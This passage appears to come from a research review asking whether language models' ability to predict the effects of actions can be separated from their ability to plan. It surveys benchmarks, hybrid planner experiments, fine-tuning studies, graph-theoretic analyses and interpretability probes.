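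Poor exploration can cause failures in both tests, since an agent can hardly learn a rule it has never seen operate. On average, people triggered 92.5% of a world's rules while exploring, compared with 69% to 83% for the five models in the main study. For four of those models, triggering more rules correlated modestly with higher scores (0.31 to 0.40). People reset every world at least once and then often repeated much the same actions, apparently to test a hypothesis. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43 worlds.

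Some errors came later, when the models kept using a rule they had inferred despite evidence against it. Warrier and colleagues noticed this mainly in masked-frame prediction. An agent that does this might do better at planning, where each action produces new evidence about what works.

AutumnBench comes closer than the other benchmarks to separating modelling failures from planning failures. Its tests use the same worlds, and during planning the agent sees the grid after every action, so it doesn't have to track the state from memory. The most useful analysis would compare the tests world by world to find out whether models ever plan well where they predict badly. But with only one attempt per test in each world, many such cases would be due to luck.

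### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 also puts agents into unfamiliar interactive games, but gives a single overall score. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists exploration, planning, memory and goal acquisition (working out what the agent is supposed to achieve) among the abilities the benchmark requires.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the foundation scores each level an agent completes by comparing the agent's action count with a human baseline. The count includes actions used to learn the rules as well as those used to reach the goal. If one agent learns the rules in 50 actions and takes the best route to the goal in 10, while another learns the rules in 20 and wanders to the goal in 40, both get the same score. The first agent was slow to learn the rules and the second planned badly, but their totals are both 60. ARC-AGI-3 therefore can't separate a modelling failure from a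 planning failure, and isn't meant to.

### Difficulty and the choice of actions

None of these studies matched its tests of prediction and planning for difficulty. The fairest comparison is between writing a plan and tracing the effects of a given plan of similar length. On PlanBench, GPT-4 did about equally badly at both. On ACPBench, o1-preview was nearly always right about single actions but often misjudged whole sequences. Errors in tracing the effects of actions could therefore explain much of these models' failure to plan.

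Granite is the main exception, because it could judge plans but hardly ever write them. However, it is an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one type of question, which is a narrow basis for a general conclusion. The results for Granite and o1-preview also don't explain why much stronger models still fail at some planning tasks.

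## Experiments that replace one component with a program

Researchers can also hand part of a language model's job to a reliable program and measure how much performance improves. The program can do the search, leaving the language model to supply the rules or predict outcomes, or it can serve as the world model, leaving the language model to choose actions. Because the task stays the same, researchers don't have to match two tests for difficulty. A large gain suggests that the replaced part was the weak one.

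A small gain is harder to interpret, because the other component may also be weak. Suppose a model predicts well enough on half of all tasks and, independently, chooses actions well enough on a tenth. If solving a task requires both, the model alone solves 5%. Perfect search raises this to 50%, but a perfect world model raises it only to 10%, even though the model's own predictions are inadequate on half of all tasks. Experiments should therefore replace each component in turn, in the same domain. None of the studies below does this cleanly.

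### GPT-4's rules and a classical planner's search

*Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (Guan et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to write PDDL rules for 41 actions. The prompt described each action in English, with some of its restrictions, and GPT-4 wrote the preconditions and effects. GPT-4 also had to invent the list of facts that the rules refer to. It went through all the actions twice, because a fact invented for a later action may matter to an earlier one.

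Graduate students who knew PDDL then marked every correction the rules needed. The third column of the table measures how much GPT-4 had to write.

| Domain | Actions | Parameters and conditions | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot with one arm | 22 | 271 | 53 |
| Logistics | 6 | 54 | 2 |
| Tyreworld | 13 | 108 | 4 |

Only three of the 59 errors were in syntax. The rest were factual, such as missing preconditions and effects, although some corrections may only have removed unnecessary conditions. GPT-4 made about 2.4 errors per household action, but only one for every three actions in the other two domains, Logistics and Tyreworld. Those two come from planning competitions, so GPT-4 may have seen published rules for them. The household domain also had more unusual restrictions.

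A language model can leave out a rule it knows when it defines an action. In one case, GPT-4 defined the action of picking up an object from a piece of furniture but left out the condition that nothing be stacked on the object, even though it had already introduced a fact for stacked objects in another action. Language models can easily state the same rule for Blocksworld, where a block can't be picked up while another block is on top of it.

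A validator caught the syntax errors in GPT-4's rules, and people explained the factual errors to the model in English. GPT-4 fixed all 56 errors after 59 messages, so the final rules contained human knowledge as well as its own. GPT-3.5 Turbo made more than 350 errors in its own rules, and it could not fix all of GPT-4's errors when the researchers asked it to.

Guan and colleagues then compared three ways of planning on 27 household and 21 Logistics tasks.

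| Planner | Household | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with feedback from a plan checker | 48% | 33% |
| Fast Downward with GPT-4's corrected rules | 95% | 100% |

The abstract counts all 48 tasks as solved, but Fast Downward failed on a few household tasks because GPT-4 had translated the goal wrongly.

Guan and colleagues conclude that language models are better at modelling what actions do than at ordering them. The results only partly support this. GPT-4 also had the rules in English when it planned, so missing rules can't explain its failures. But Fast Downward both tracks states and searches, and GPT-4 may have been bad at either. The experiment therefore separates knowing the rules from using them, but it doesn't separate prediction from search.

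None of the three conditions used the uncorrected rules, so the experiment also doesn't show how many plans would have worked with GPT-4's knowledge alone. Many would probably have failed, because the rules had more than two errors per household action.

GPT-4's general knowledge did influence its choice of actions, which gave its plans an advantage. Some household requests specified an order, such as bringing a fork before a plate, that the PDDL rules could not express. All of GPT-4's plans respected the order, even when they were invalid for other reasons. GPT-4 also rarely took odd but legal actions, such as putting an unused knife on a toaster, which Fast Downward occasionally did.

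### LLM-Modulo

The middle row of the table is an early test of what Kambhampati's group calls LLM-Modulo, in which a language model proposes a whole plan and an outside program checks it. If the program finds a fault, it reports the fault to the model, which tries again. However unreliable the model is, the system accepts only plans that are valid under the checker's rules, but it may never find a valid plan.

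GPT-4 got up to eight rounds of feedback per task. The validator VAL identified each unmet precondition or goal, and GPT-4 translated the message into English for the planning model. This tripled the success rate on household tasks, but GPT-4 often repeated the same plan or made new mistakes while fixing old ones. OpenAI's o1-preview later used a checker much more effectively and solved nearly all the long Blocksworld tasks with it. The tasks were different, but the contrast suggests that GPT-4 failed partly because it used the corrections poorly.

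These gains don't isolate the model's choice of actions either. The model gets more attempts, and it must still track states in each one because the checker finds tracking errors only after the model has written a plan.

### Reasoning via Planning

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) came closer to replacing only the search. Its method, Reasoning via Planning, prompts a language model to rate possible actions, and separately prompts the same model to predict the state that an action would produce.

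A program coordinates these roles by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences. In each round, it starts at the initial state and follows the tree downwards. At each state s it takes the action a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + w √(ln N(s) / N(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the estimated future reward of the action, N(s) is the number of earlier visits to the state, and N(s, a) is the number of visits to the state that the action leads to. The first term is larger for actions that have gone well so far, the second is larger for actions that the search has rarely tried, and w sets the balance between them. When the program reaches the edge of the tree, it adds new actions and the model predicts their results. The program then simulates further actions until the sequence ends, and uses the rewards to update Q along the path. In Blocksworld, an action earns more reward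 if the model assigns it a higher probability and if the predicted state meets more of the goal.

Hao and colleagues tested the method with LLaMA-33B, an open model from Meta, on tasks that take up to six actions.

| Method | 2 actions | 4 actions | 6 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, one plan | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, at least one of ten plans valid | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B with tree search, 10 rounds | 100% | 86% | 26% |
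| LLaMA-33B with tree search, 20 rounds | 100% | 88% | 42% |
| GPT-4, one plan | 50% | 63% | 40% |

The second row shows that more attempts can't explain the gain. Hao and colleagues attribute the failures of ordinary prompting to the lack of an internal world model. That explanation fits poorly with their method, which gets its predictions from the same network. A better explanation is that LLaMA-33B could predict single steps well enough for short tasks but did not use this ability effectively when it wrote a whole plan at once.

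Besides searching, the program generated the list of legal actions from the rules, so the model never had to check preconditions. The model predicted only what changed, and the program updated the rest of the state and compared it with the goal. This help may have been nearly enough by itself on the shortest tasks. Hao and colleagues count up to 5⁶, or 15,625, possible sequences of six actions, which implies at most 25 sequences of two. But the model's ratings also mattered, since Hao and colleagues found the reward for likely actions essential for planning.

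With the larger Llama 2 70B and ten rounds of search, success on the full set of about 600 tasks rose from 5% to 51%. Success was only 9% on tasks that needed 12 actions. In longer plans, prediction errors have more chances to build up and ten rounds cover a much smaller share of the possible sequences, so the lower success rate could come from the predictions, the search or both.

### SimPlan

SimPlan, the planner from *What's the Plan?*, uses an outside world model. Because language models often predicted states wrongly in that study's tests, SimPlan leaves this job to standard planning software, which computes each state and lists the legal actions. A language model estimates P(aᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, G), the probability that an action is the right one given the current state and the goal. A search program then extends the partial plan with the lowest cost,

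−(1/n) Σ log P(aᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, G),

where n is the number of actions so far. The search can return to an earlier plan if the current one stops looking promising.

SimPlan solved every test task of the size it had trained on. The table shows results on much larger tasks, which took 357 actions on average. The second system has the same kind of search and access to correct states but no language model. It prefers states in which more parts of the goal are complete.

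| System | Blocksworld | Ferry | Grippers | Depots | Minigrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Search that counts completed goals | 0% | 100% | 96% | 0% | 22% |
| SimPlan | 56% | 100% | 100% | 12% | 86% |

The language model contributed almost nothing in Ferry and Grippers, because the programs could solve nearly every task without it. It clearly helped in Blocksworld and Minigrid, where achieving parts of the goal in the wrong order creates extra work or blocks the way.

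SimPlan replaces the search as well as the world model, and its language model is part of Flan-T5, a far smaller model than GPT-4 that the researchers trained specifically to rank actions. Its results therefore don't show what GPT-4 could do with a perfect world model.

When the researchers stopped updating the state, SimPlan's average success on three domains fell from 81% to 21%. They take this as a sign of how hard world modelling is for language models. But success fell even further, to 19%, when they left out a training step that shuffled object labels. So a large drop shows that a system relied on a component, but not that the component supplied an ability language models lack.

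### Agents with a simulator

A cleaner way to replace the world model is to leave the agent unchanged and offer it a simulator. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) did this with nine models that can process images, in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*. The agents crossed a frozen lake with holes in it, navigated a house, controlled a robot arm and played Sokoban. Before acting, they could try an action in an exact copy of the environment, so the simulator's predictions were always right.

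| Model | Tasks in which it used the simulator | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |

Access to the simulator lowered the average success of six of the nine models. Only the two GPT-5 models improved, and only slightly. Average usage fell below 1%, the figure mentioned in the abstract, only on a separate set of visual questions, where the simulator was a video generator. The abstract also reports that agents misused about 15% of the simulated outcomes. Some went in circles or kept replanning without making progress, and others misread the result. Agents often simulated only the action they already favoured, to confirm it, instead of comparing alternatives.

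An exact simulator should have helped the agents a great deal if inaccurate predictions had been their only problem. Qian and colleagues conclude that the main weakness lies in deciding when to simulate, interpreting the result and acting on it. This seems right for most of the models, but the experiment's design also limited how much the simulator could help. In the paper's algorithm, each simulated action uses one of a limited number of turns. An agent that simulates every action first has half as many turns for real actions, which may be one reason success fell further when Qian and colleagues made simulation compulsory. The agents also saw the real result after every action, so in tasks where they could undo a mistake, they learned little more from simulating an action than from trying it.

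GPT-5's results fit this explanation. Its success rate rose from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban, where a wrong move can be fatal, but hardly changed in the other two tasks. The usage rates suggest 64 tasks of each kind, which would mean GPT-5 solved only about eight more lake tasks and five more Sokoban puzzles.

Agents may do better if they don't have to decide when to ask for predictions. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent predictions directly. The agent chose the same action as a reference agent more often with perfect predictions than with none, and less often with noisy ones.

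Their other results suggest that better predictions don't always lead to much better planning. In a simulated science laboratory, a memory of past outcomes helped Google's Gemma 4 26B predict what it would see next. When Zhang and colleagues cleared this memory before each new sequence, the share of exactly correct predictions fell from 52% to 21%. Clearing it before each planning task lowered the success rate by only about one percentage point. But the planning agent could correct itself after seeing the real result of each action, and it kept its memory through five attempts at the same task. Clearing the memory therefore removed less of its benefit in the planning test than in the prediction test.

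### Plans for Diplomacy

The simulator and planning programs described so far covered worlds with a single agent. In Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets across a map of Europe to capture supply centres. They write their orders in secret, and fixed rules then resolve them all together. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the game to compare language models with an engine that applies these rules exactly.

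The models could learn the rules fairly well. After fine-tuning on 20,000 examples, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 predicted the whole next board correctly 65% of the time when it had every player's orders. Its accuracy fell to 21% when it had only one player's orders and had to anticipate the rest.

Ni and colleagues then had an agent play for ten phases, both in the engine and inside a language model that predicted each new board from the agent's orders alone. The agent succeeded if it finished with at least as many supply centres as it started with. It succeeded more often inside the fine-tuned models and GPT-6-Sol than in the engine, so these models made the game look easier than it was. When the researchers replayed the orders chosen inside the models in the engine, those orders succeeded far less often than plans made in the engine. Part of this second gap may arise because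 an agent playing in the engine can respond to each real board, while a replayed plan continues with its old orders after the game has diverged.

The next experiment replaced only the world model. An agent generated several possible sets of orders, a model predicted the board after each, and the agent chose the one with the best prediction. When the model had the other players' orders, choosing from more options helped. With ten options, a small Qwen3 model trained on 320,000 examples did nearly as well as the engine. Without those orders, the agent gained almost nothing, although the model predicted larger gains as the number of options grew.

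Some of this overconfidence would arise even if the predictions were right on average, because choosing the best-looking option favours those that the model has overrated. If ten options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chosen one will look about 1.5 standard deviations better than it is. A planner with a weak world model can therefore overestimate its choice more as it considers more options. The experiment traces the main fault to predicting what the other players will do. The failures in Blocksworld are a different problem, because nobody else acts there.

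Ni and colleagues also found a sign that learning to predict helps a model learn to act. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to imitate the agent's orders in 1,000 successful games, and it then succeeded 47.5% of the time. When they first trained the model to predict boards, its success rate after imitation training rose to 55% with 20,000 prediction examples and 59.5% with 320,000. Some of this benefit may have come from familiarity with the game's notation.

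### From repairs to separate parts

When a program takes over one task and the combined system succeeds, the model must be good enough at its remaining task, at least with the program's help. For example, LLaMA-33B's predictions were good enough for short Blocksworld tasks. Such a success does not show that prediction and planning are separate parts of the network, or that one of them was faulty.

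But a network with a single ability could produce the same result. Suppose a task requires ten predictions and ten choices, and a network makes both in the same way, with a 90% chance of getting each one right. If its errors are independent, it solves 12% of tasks on its own (0.9²⁰). If a program takes over either the predictions or the choices, the network solves 35% (0.9¹⁰). Either replacement nearly triples its success rate, although the network has no separate part for either job.

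Unequal gains from replacing prediction and choice with programs would not prove that the model has a separate part for each. Suppose a task requires five predictions and fifteen choices, and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. A program that makes the choices perfectly raises success to 59%, while one that makes the predictions perfectly raises it only to 21%. The gains differ only because the task requires more choices than predictions. Reasoning via Planning uses the same weights for both jobs, and the known division between them is in the prompts and the surrounding program.

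## Training experiments with known rules

Anyone who tests a finished product such as GPT-5 has to guess what its developer trained it on, and two such products usually differ in many ways. Researchers can avoid both problems by training models themselves in a domain whose rules they know exactly. They can vary only the training data, and a program can work out which actions are legal in any state. Models that start from the same weights also share a design, whereas neuropsychologists can only assume that their patients' brains do. But these models are small and narrow, so the experiments are better evidence of how prediction and planning can be related than of what the strongest models can do.

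### Optimal plans and random walks

Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, fine-tuned Google's open model Gemma 2, in its 9-billion-parameter version, to write whole plans. They used Blocksworld and a simplified Logistics domain with one aeroplane and no trucks. Each training example gave a goal, a start state and a sequence of legal actions, and the sequences came from three sources:

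- **Optimal plans.** Fast Downward supplied short, purposeful plans.
- **Random walks.** A program took a few random legal actions and declared the state it ended in to be the goal.
- **Random walks without repeats.** The program also rejected any action that led back to a state it had already visited, so it travelled further from the start.

Emami and colleagues cut all three sets to the same size, about 22,000 plans for Blocksworld and 16,000 for Logistics, and repeated each training run three times.

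They then tested planning on new tasks with three to five blocks, the sizes used in training, and with six to ten blocks. To test knowledge of the rules, they stopped each model partway through one of its own valid plans and compared the probabilities it assigned to every possible next action, legal or not. A model passed only if it ranked every legal action above every illegal one. This test is strict because, with five blocks, at most five of the 50 possible actions are legal at any moment.

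| Measure | Optimal plans | Random walks | Random walks without repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals reached, familiar Blocksworld | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| Goals reached, familiar Logistics | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Legal actions all ranked first, Blocksworld | 9% | 80% | 36% |
| Legal actions all ranked first, Logistics | 4% | 82% | 33% |
| Goals reached, six blocks | 59% | 0% | 53% |
| Plans with only legal actions, six blocks | 64% | 72% | 53% |
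| Goals reached, ten blocks | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Plans with only legal actions, ten blocks | 10% | 58% | 4% |

The models trained on optimal plans look like the counterpart of the patient KF, since they planned almost perfectly in a world whose rules they seemed not to have learned. The models trained on random walks showed the reverse pattern. They did far better on the rules, and with six blocks 72% of their plans broke none, but no plan reached the goal. Together the two results have the form of a double dissociation.

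However, the crossing appears only if we combine results from different task sizes. On familiar sizes, the random-walk models planned about as well as the others. On larger tasks, they also lost the ability to give legal actions higher probabilities than illegal ones. Many of their plans at that size may have been legal partly because they were short. According to the paper, the training walks had only two to five actions, while tasks with six or more blocks often need many more. A model that stops after a few actions has few chances to break a rule, but it is also unlikely to reach the goal.

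The random walks not only lacked a purpose but also repeated states, unlike optimal plans. Once Emami and colleagues removed the repeated states, models trained on random walks did almost as well with six blocks as models trained on optimal plans (53% versus 59%). The difference means little, because the results for optimal plans had a standard deviation of 27 points across the three runs.

### What the ranking test measures

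The probability that a model gives an action during planning depends on the goal as well as the rules. A model trained on optimal plans learns to put nearly all its probability on one action. The other legal actions get almost none, as do the illegal ones, so the order in which the model ranks them hardly affects its plans. The test therefore measures a policy, in Zhu's sense of a rule for choosing actions, and penalises a model for concentrating its probability on one action. Some of the 9% may not reflect knowledge of alternatives either, because when all the blocks form one tower and the hand is empty, only one action is legal, and a model passes by ranking it first.

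The results from walks without repeats support this reading. After the hand picks up a block from the table, it can legally put the block straight back, but it never does so in these walks. Models trained on them passed the ranking test less than half as often as models trained on ordinary random walks. Emami and colleagues suggest this explanation for the gap. It fits poorly with their broader conclusion that training data covering more states produces a more accurate world model, since the walks without repeats were meant to cover more states.

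Emami and colleagues also looked for the rules inside the models using linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's activations. The probes distinguished legal from illegal actions almost perfectly in every model, including those trained on optimal plans. This held with six to ten blocks, even in the random-walk models that reached no goals. So the low ranking scores don't show that the optimal-plan models lacked the rules, and the resemblance to KF largely disappears. The opposite failure also appears when measured with probes, because the random-walk models still carried information about legality on tasks they couldn't solve.

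In the random-walk models, the probes were perfectly accurate about whether the hand was empty but much less accurate about which block was on which, perhaps because any particular pair of blocks is rarely stacked. Emami and colleagues did not alter the activations to see whether the plans changed, so the models may not have used the information the probes found.

The gap between tracking and planning was wider in one variant than in the main results. Emami and colleagues trained some models to write out the full state after every action. After one such model was trained on random walks in Logistics, 97% of its plans were legal and only 3% contained a wrong state prediction, but it reached just 5% of its goals. Accurate tracking was clearly not enough for planning here. The cause was probably too little training rather than a lasting division between the abilities, because the state-writing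 models' average success rose to 97% when the researchers gave those trained on random walks more examples.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

A pretrained model like Gemma may already have learned something about stacking blocks. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, avoided this problem by training networks from scratch on taxi routes in Manhattan. The training data did not include the street map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Each training sequence contained only an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one network on shortest routes and another on random walks.

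Both networks predicted a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, and the shortest-path network found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time. But predicting legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

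They therefore compared whole continuations. A network should accept the same further directions after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, and different directions after routes that lead to different places. They also forced the networks off course by replacing some of their turns with randomly chosen legal ones.

| Test | Shortest-path network | Random-walk network |
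|---|---|---|
| Treats routes to the same place alike (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Finds the continuations that tell two places apart (1 is perfect) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no forced turns | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns forced | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% forced | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 50% forced | 0% | 97% |
| Valid routes, 75% forced | 0% | 74% |

The fall from 99% to 69% suggests that a single forced turn was usually enough to make a route fail, whereas a driver with an accurate map would find another way. The training routes for the shortest-path network averaged about 40 tokens, so if 1% of turns are forced, only about a third of routes contain a forced turn, and about a third of routes failed.

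Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello. A network trained on artificial games kept playing almost perfectly after forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. In both domains, a network trained on skilled behaviour learned what usually happens next, but not how to handle positions that skilled behaviour rarely produces.

They also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. The map contained impossible streets, including one labelled north-west that ran east, and they concluded that even this network had an incoherent map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same network's activations and disagree. They could identify the current intersection from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited the activations to move the taxi's apparent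 position, the network chose the right turn for the new position in 93% of 200 test cases, compared with 8% after edits towards random intersections. The network therefore stored the map and used it to choose turns.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute its errors to losing track of its position on that map. Thousands of intersections share a small part of the network's internal space, so when the signal for the current position weakens, the signal for another intersection can override it. This tends to happen late in a long route when the destination is still far away, which almost never occurred in training. Reinforcing the signal for the correct position after every move raised success from 63% to 72% on a test with 75% forced turns. More than a quarter of routes still failed, so a weak position signal is probably only part of the problem.

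This network also has partly separate mechanisms for following rules and pursuing a goal. One raises the probability of legal turns at the current intersection. The other, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, favours turns towards the destination. Removing the compass left the turns legal but severely reduced the network's ability to reach distant destinations. The experiment altered a single network directly, so differences in training or task difficulty can't explain the result, as they might explain a gap between two test scores.

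Vafa and colleagues' conclusion holds up much better for the shortest-path network. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of its intersections to the same standard, though it did have a working compass. (The original study's probe found the current intersection in 91% of cases, but that figure was an average over positions on test routes, whereas the newer standard had to be met for each intersection.) Of the networks in these experiments, this one comes closest to KF, since it planned excellent routes with a poor map, though it succeeded only on undisturbed routes. It was also smaller than the random-walk network and had about a thirtieth as many training sequences, so the kind of data may not be the only cause of its poor map. A third network, trained on noisy shortest paths, also had a poor map, although it was as large as the random-walk network and had a third as many training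 sequences.

A network that learns a more accurate map doesn't necessarily navigate much better. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a method that trains a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. Beckmann and colleagues compared two random-walk networks of equal size, one trained with this method and one without. With the method, the share of street connections the researchers could recover rose from 82% to 95%, but success with forced turns rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

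### Path-finding in a small graph

Theoretical work on simpler worlds helps explain why the choice of training data matters so much. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ALPINE*, treat planning as finding a path through a directed graph, in which nodes stand for states and edges for legal actions. A training sequence names a source, a target and the nodes on one path between them. To continue a path from node i to target t, it is enough to choose a node k that meets two conditions:

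- A(i, k) = 1, which means that an edge leads from i to k;
- R(t, k) = 1, which means that t can be reached from k.

The adjacency table A is this world's action model. The reachability table R contains what a planner would otherwise have to search for.

Wang and colleagues prove that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can store both tables with a single layer. Training does not necessarily put them there. In a simplified network of this kind, the score for moving to k is

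score(k) = Wᴹ(i, k) + Wⱽ(t, k),

where the first weight depends on the current node and the second on the target. Ordinary next-token training keeps lowering the first weight if the step from i to k never occurs in the data. It keeps lowering the second if k never appears after the source on a training path to t. The network thus learns the edges it has seen, but only the part of R that complete training paths have displayed.

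Suppose a graph has three edges, A→B, B→C and A→D, and the training data consists of these three one-step paths. The network must then find a path from A to C. In the table, 1 means a high weight and 0 means a low one.

| Next node | Edge from A seen in training | Seen after the source on a path to C | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | No, dead end |
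| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | No, illegal jump |

B's score doesn't reflect that B leads to C, because B appeared in the training data only as the source of paths to C. The network therefore can't distinguish the right move from a dead end or an illegal jump to the goal. If the training data also included a path from another node through B to C, B's score would rise to 2 and the network would choose correctly.

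This example is a single dissociation with a known cause. The network has learned every edge, so its action model is complete, and a search program with the same three edges would find the path. But the network lacks a way to combine A→B with B→C. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the earlier experiments accuracy exceeded 90% when the training paths covered a pair directly or from one edge away, but fell to about 60% for pairs like A and C.

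Zhong and colleagues propose training the network to predict several nodes ahead. If it has learned that k leads to k′ and that k′ leads to the target, errors in its two-step predictions raise the score of k, so it can learn connections that don't appear in any single training path. The same process can make it learn edges that don't exist, but their experiments on artificial graphs and Blocksworld suggest that the benefit outweighs this harm and planning improves.

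### What reinforcement learning adds

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, extend the analysis to reinforcement learning. They first show what supervised training converges to when a network's choice depends only on the target t and the current node i:

P(k | t, i) = N(t, i, k) / Σₖ′ N(t, i, k′).

N(t, i, k) is the number of times paths in the training data move from i to k on the way to t. The network reproduces these frequencies, but if no training path to t visits i, the network's output can be anything. The formula may also explain why Gemma's ranking scores varied so much. Most legal alternatives have a count of zero in optimal plans, while many have a positive count in random walks.

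Policy gradient, the family of methods behind much reasoning training, lets the network generate its own paths and rewards the valid ones. Wang and colleagues prove that, when the reward is 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise, each update is the same as supervised training on the valid paths the network just produced. The advantage comes from exploration. In the example, a network that chooses among B, D and C at random will sometimes write A→B→C. That path earns a reward, so it becomes training data and supplies the missing connection. The network learns nothing about B if it never tries it.

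In these experiments, policy gradient improved accuracy on new pairs of nodes, while further supervised training on the old data reduced it. But with policy gradient, the variety of paths kept shrinking even after the network solved every training pair. Suppose two routes are equally good and one turns up, by chance, six times in a batch of ten. The update makes that route more likely, so it will probably turn up more often in the next batch too, and this continues until the network stops producing the other route. The network eventually produced only one path per pair, and accuracy on new pairs began to fall. A penalty for departing from the original network preserved variety but limited how much the network could improve.

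The second method, Q-learning, trains the score of each move to equal its immediate reward plus the best score available afterwards. If the only reward is for completing a valid path, all moves other than a direct step to the target end up with the same score, and accuracy drops to nearly zero. Wang and colleagues instead gave a reward of 1 for reaching the target and a penalty of 1 for any step along an edge that doesn't exist. The score for moving from i to k then approaches

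A(i, k) + R(t, k) − 1.

On the way from A to C, B now scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, while D and C both score 0, so the tie disappears. Several good moves would each score 1, and training would not push the network to abandon any of them. The proof assumes that the network keeps trying every combination of target, current node and next node during training. The step-by-step penalty also requires a trainer who can check each move, so Q-learning works here because the network learns the rules as well as the goal from the reward.

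Learning to plan can also improve a network's knowledge of the rules. Wang and colleagues represented four-block Blocksworld as a graph of 73 arrangements and trained a network on 50,000 paths through it. The paths included every legal move at least once, but supervised training gave some of the rarer moves low weights. Both kinds of reinforcement learning improved the learned adjacency table, and Q-learning recovered nearly all of it.

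These results come mainly from one-layer networks that choose each node without written reasoning and have a separate token for every state. Ten blocks have too many states for that approach. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved obfuscated tasks far larger than ten blocks, so they can't have relied on a stored table of which states lead where. The theory also does not cover chain of thought, which gives these models another way to join A→B to B→C, by writing down the first step and continuing from there.

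## What models represent compared with how they act

Using probes, Emami and colleagues found information about which actions were legal even in planners that failed. Reading out such information is not enough to show whether it affects a network's choices.

### What a probe can show

A probe can read information that the rest of the network doesn't use. Suppose a network scores an action as 3h₁ + 0h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are activations, and h₂ is 1 when a door is open and 0 when it is closed. A probe that reads h₂ will always be right about the door, but h₂ doesn't affect the score.

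A probe may also work out the answer itself. If a network stores only the agent's position on a fixed map, a probe can still report whether there is a wall to the left, because it can learn during training which positions have one. Researchers limit this by keeping probes simple, testing them on new states and comparing them with probes that receive only the raw input.

A more direct test is to change the activations and see whether behaviour changes to match, as Beckmann and colleagues did when they moved a taxi's apparent position. If behaviour doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may store a second copy of the information elsewhere, or the edit may produce a combination of activations that never normally occurs and that the network can't use.

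### A Sokoban agent with an internal plan

The clearest case of a network using an internal plan comes from outside language models. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned Sokoban from rewards alone, without being given a model of the game or a search procedure. Its internal cells form an 8×8 grid like the puzzle, and it updates them three times before each move.

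For each square, simple probes read the direction in which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either reading could also be "never". These probes did far better than probes given only the puzzle. When drawn as arrows on the board, the readings usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a short route that wouldn't work with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps before moving, the plans read by the probes became more accurate.

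They then rewrote the plans. For each answer k, such as "left" or "never", a probe has learned a direction wₖ among the activations. Adding it to the activations g at one square,

g ← g + wₖ,

pushes the network towards representing that answer there. The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box by either kind of route. They wrote "never" along the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, compared with edits of similar size in random directions.

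| Layer edited | Long walk, probe's direction | Long walk, random direction | Long push, probe's direction | Long push, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The results of the random edits varied widely, but the gap is large enough to be good evidence that the agent acts on these plans. Planning and predicting also seem to share a representation in this agent. "A box will leave this square to the left" is both a prediction about the world and a statement of what the agent will do. Bush and colleagues did not look for rules of Sokoban stored apart from the plan, so their study can't show whether knowledge of the rules and planning can be separated. It also leaves open whether a more general network would learn to plan in a more general environment. This network practised a single game for 250 million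 steps, and its layout matched the board.

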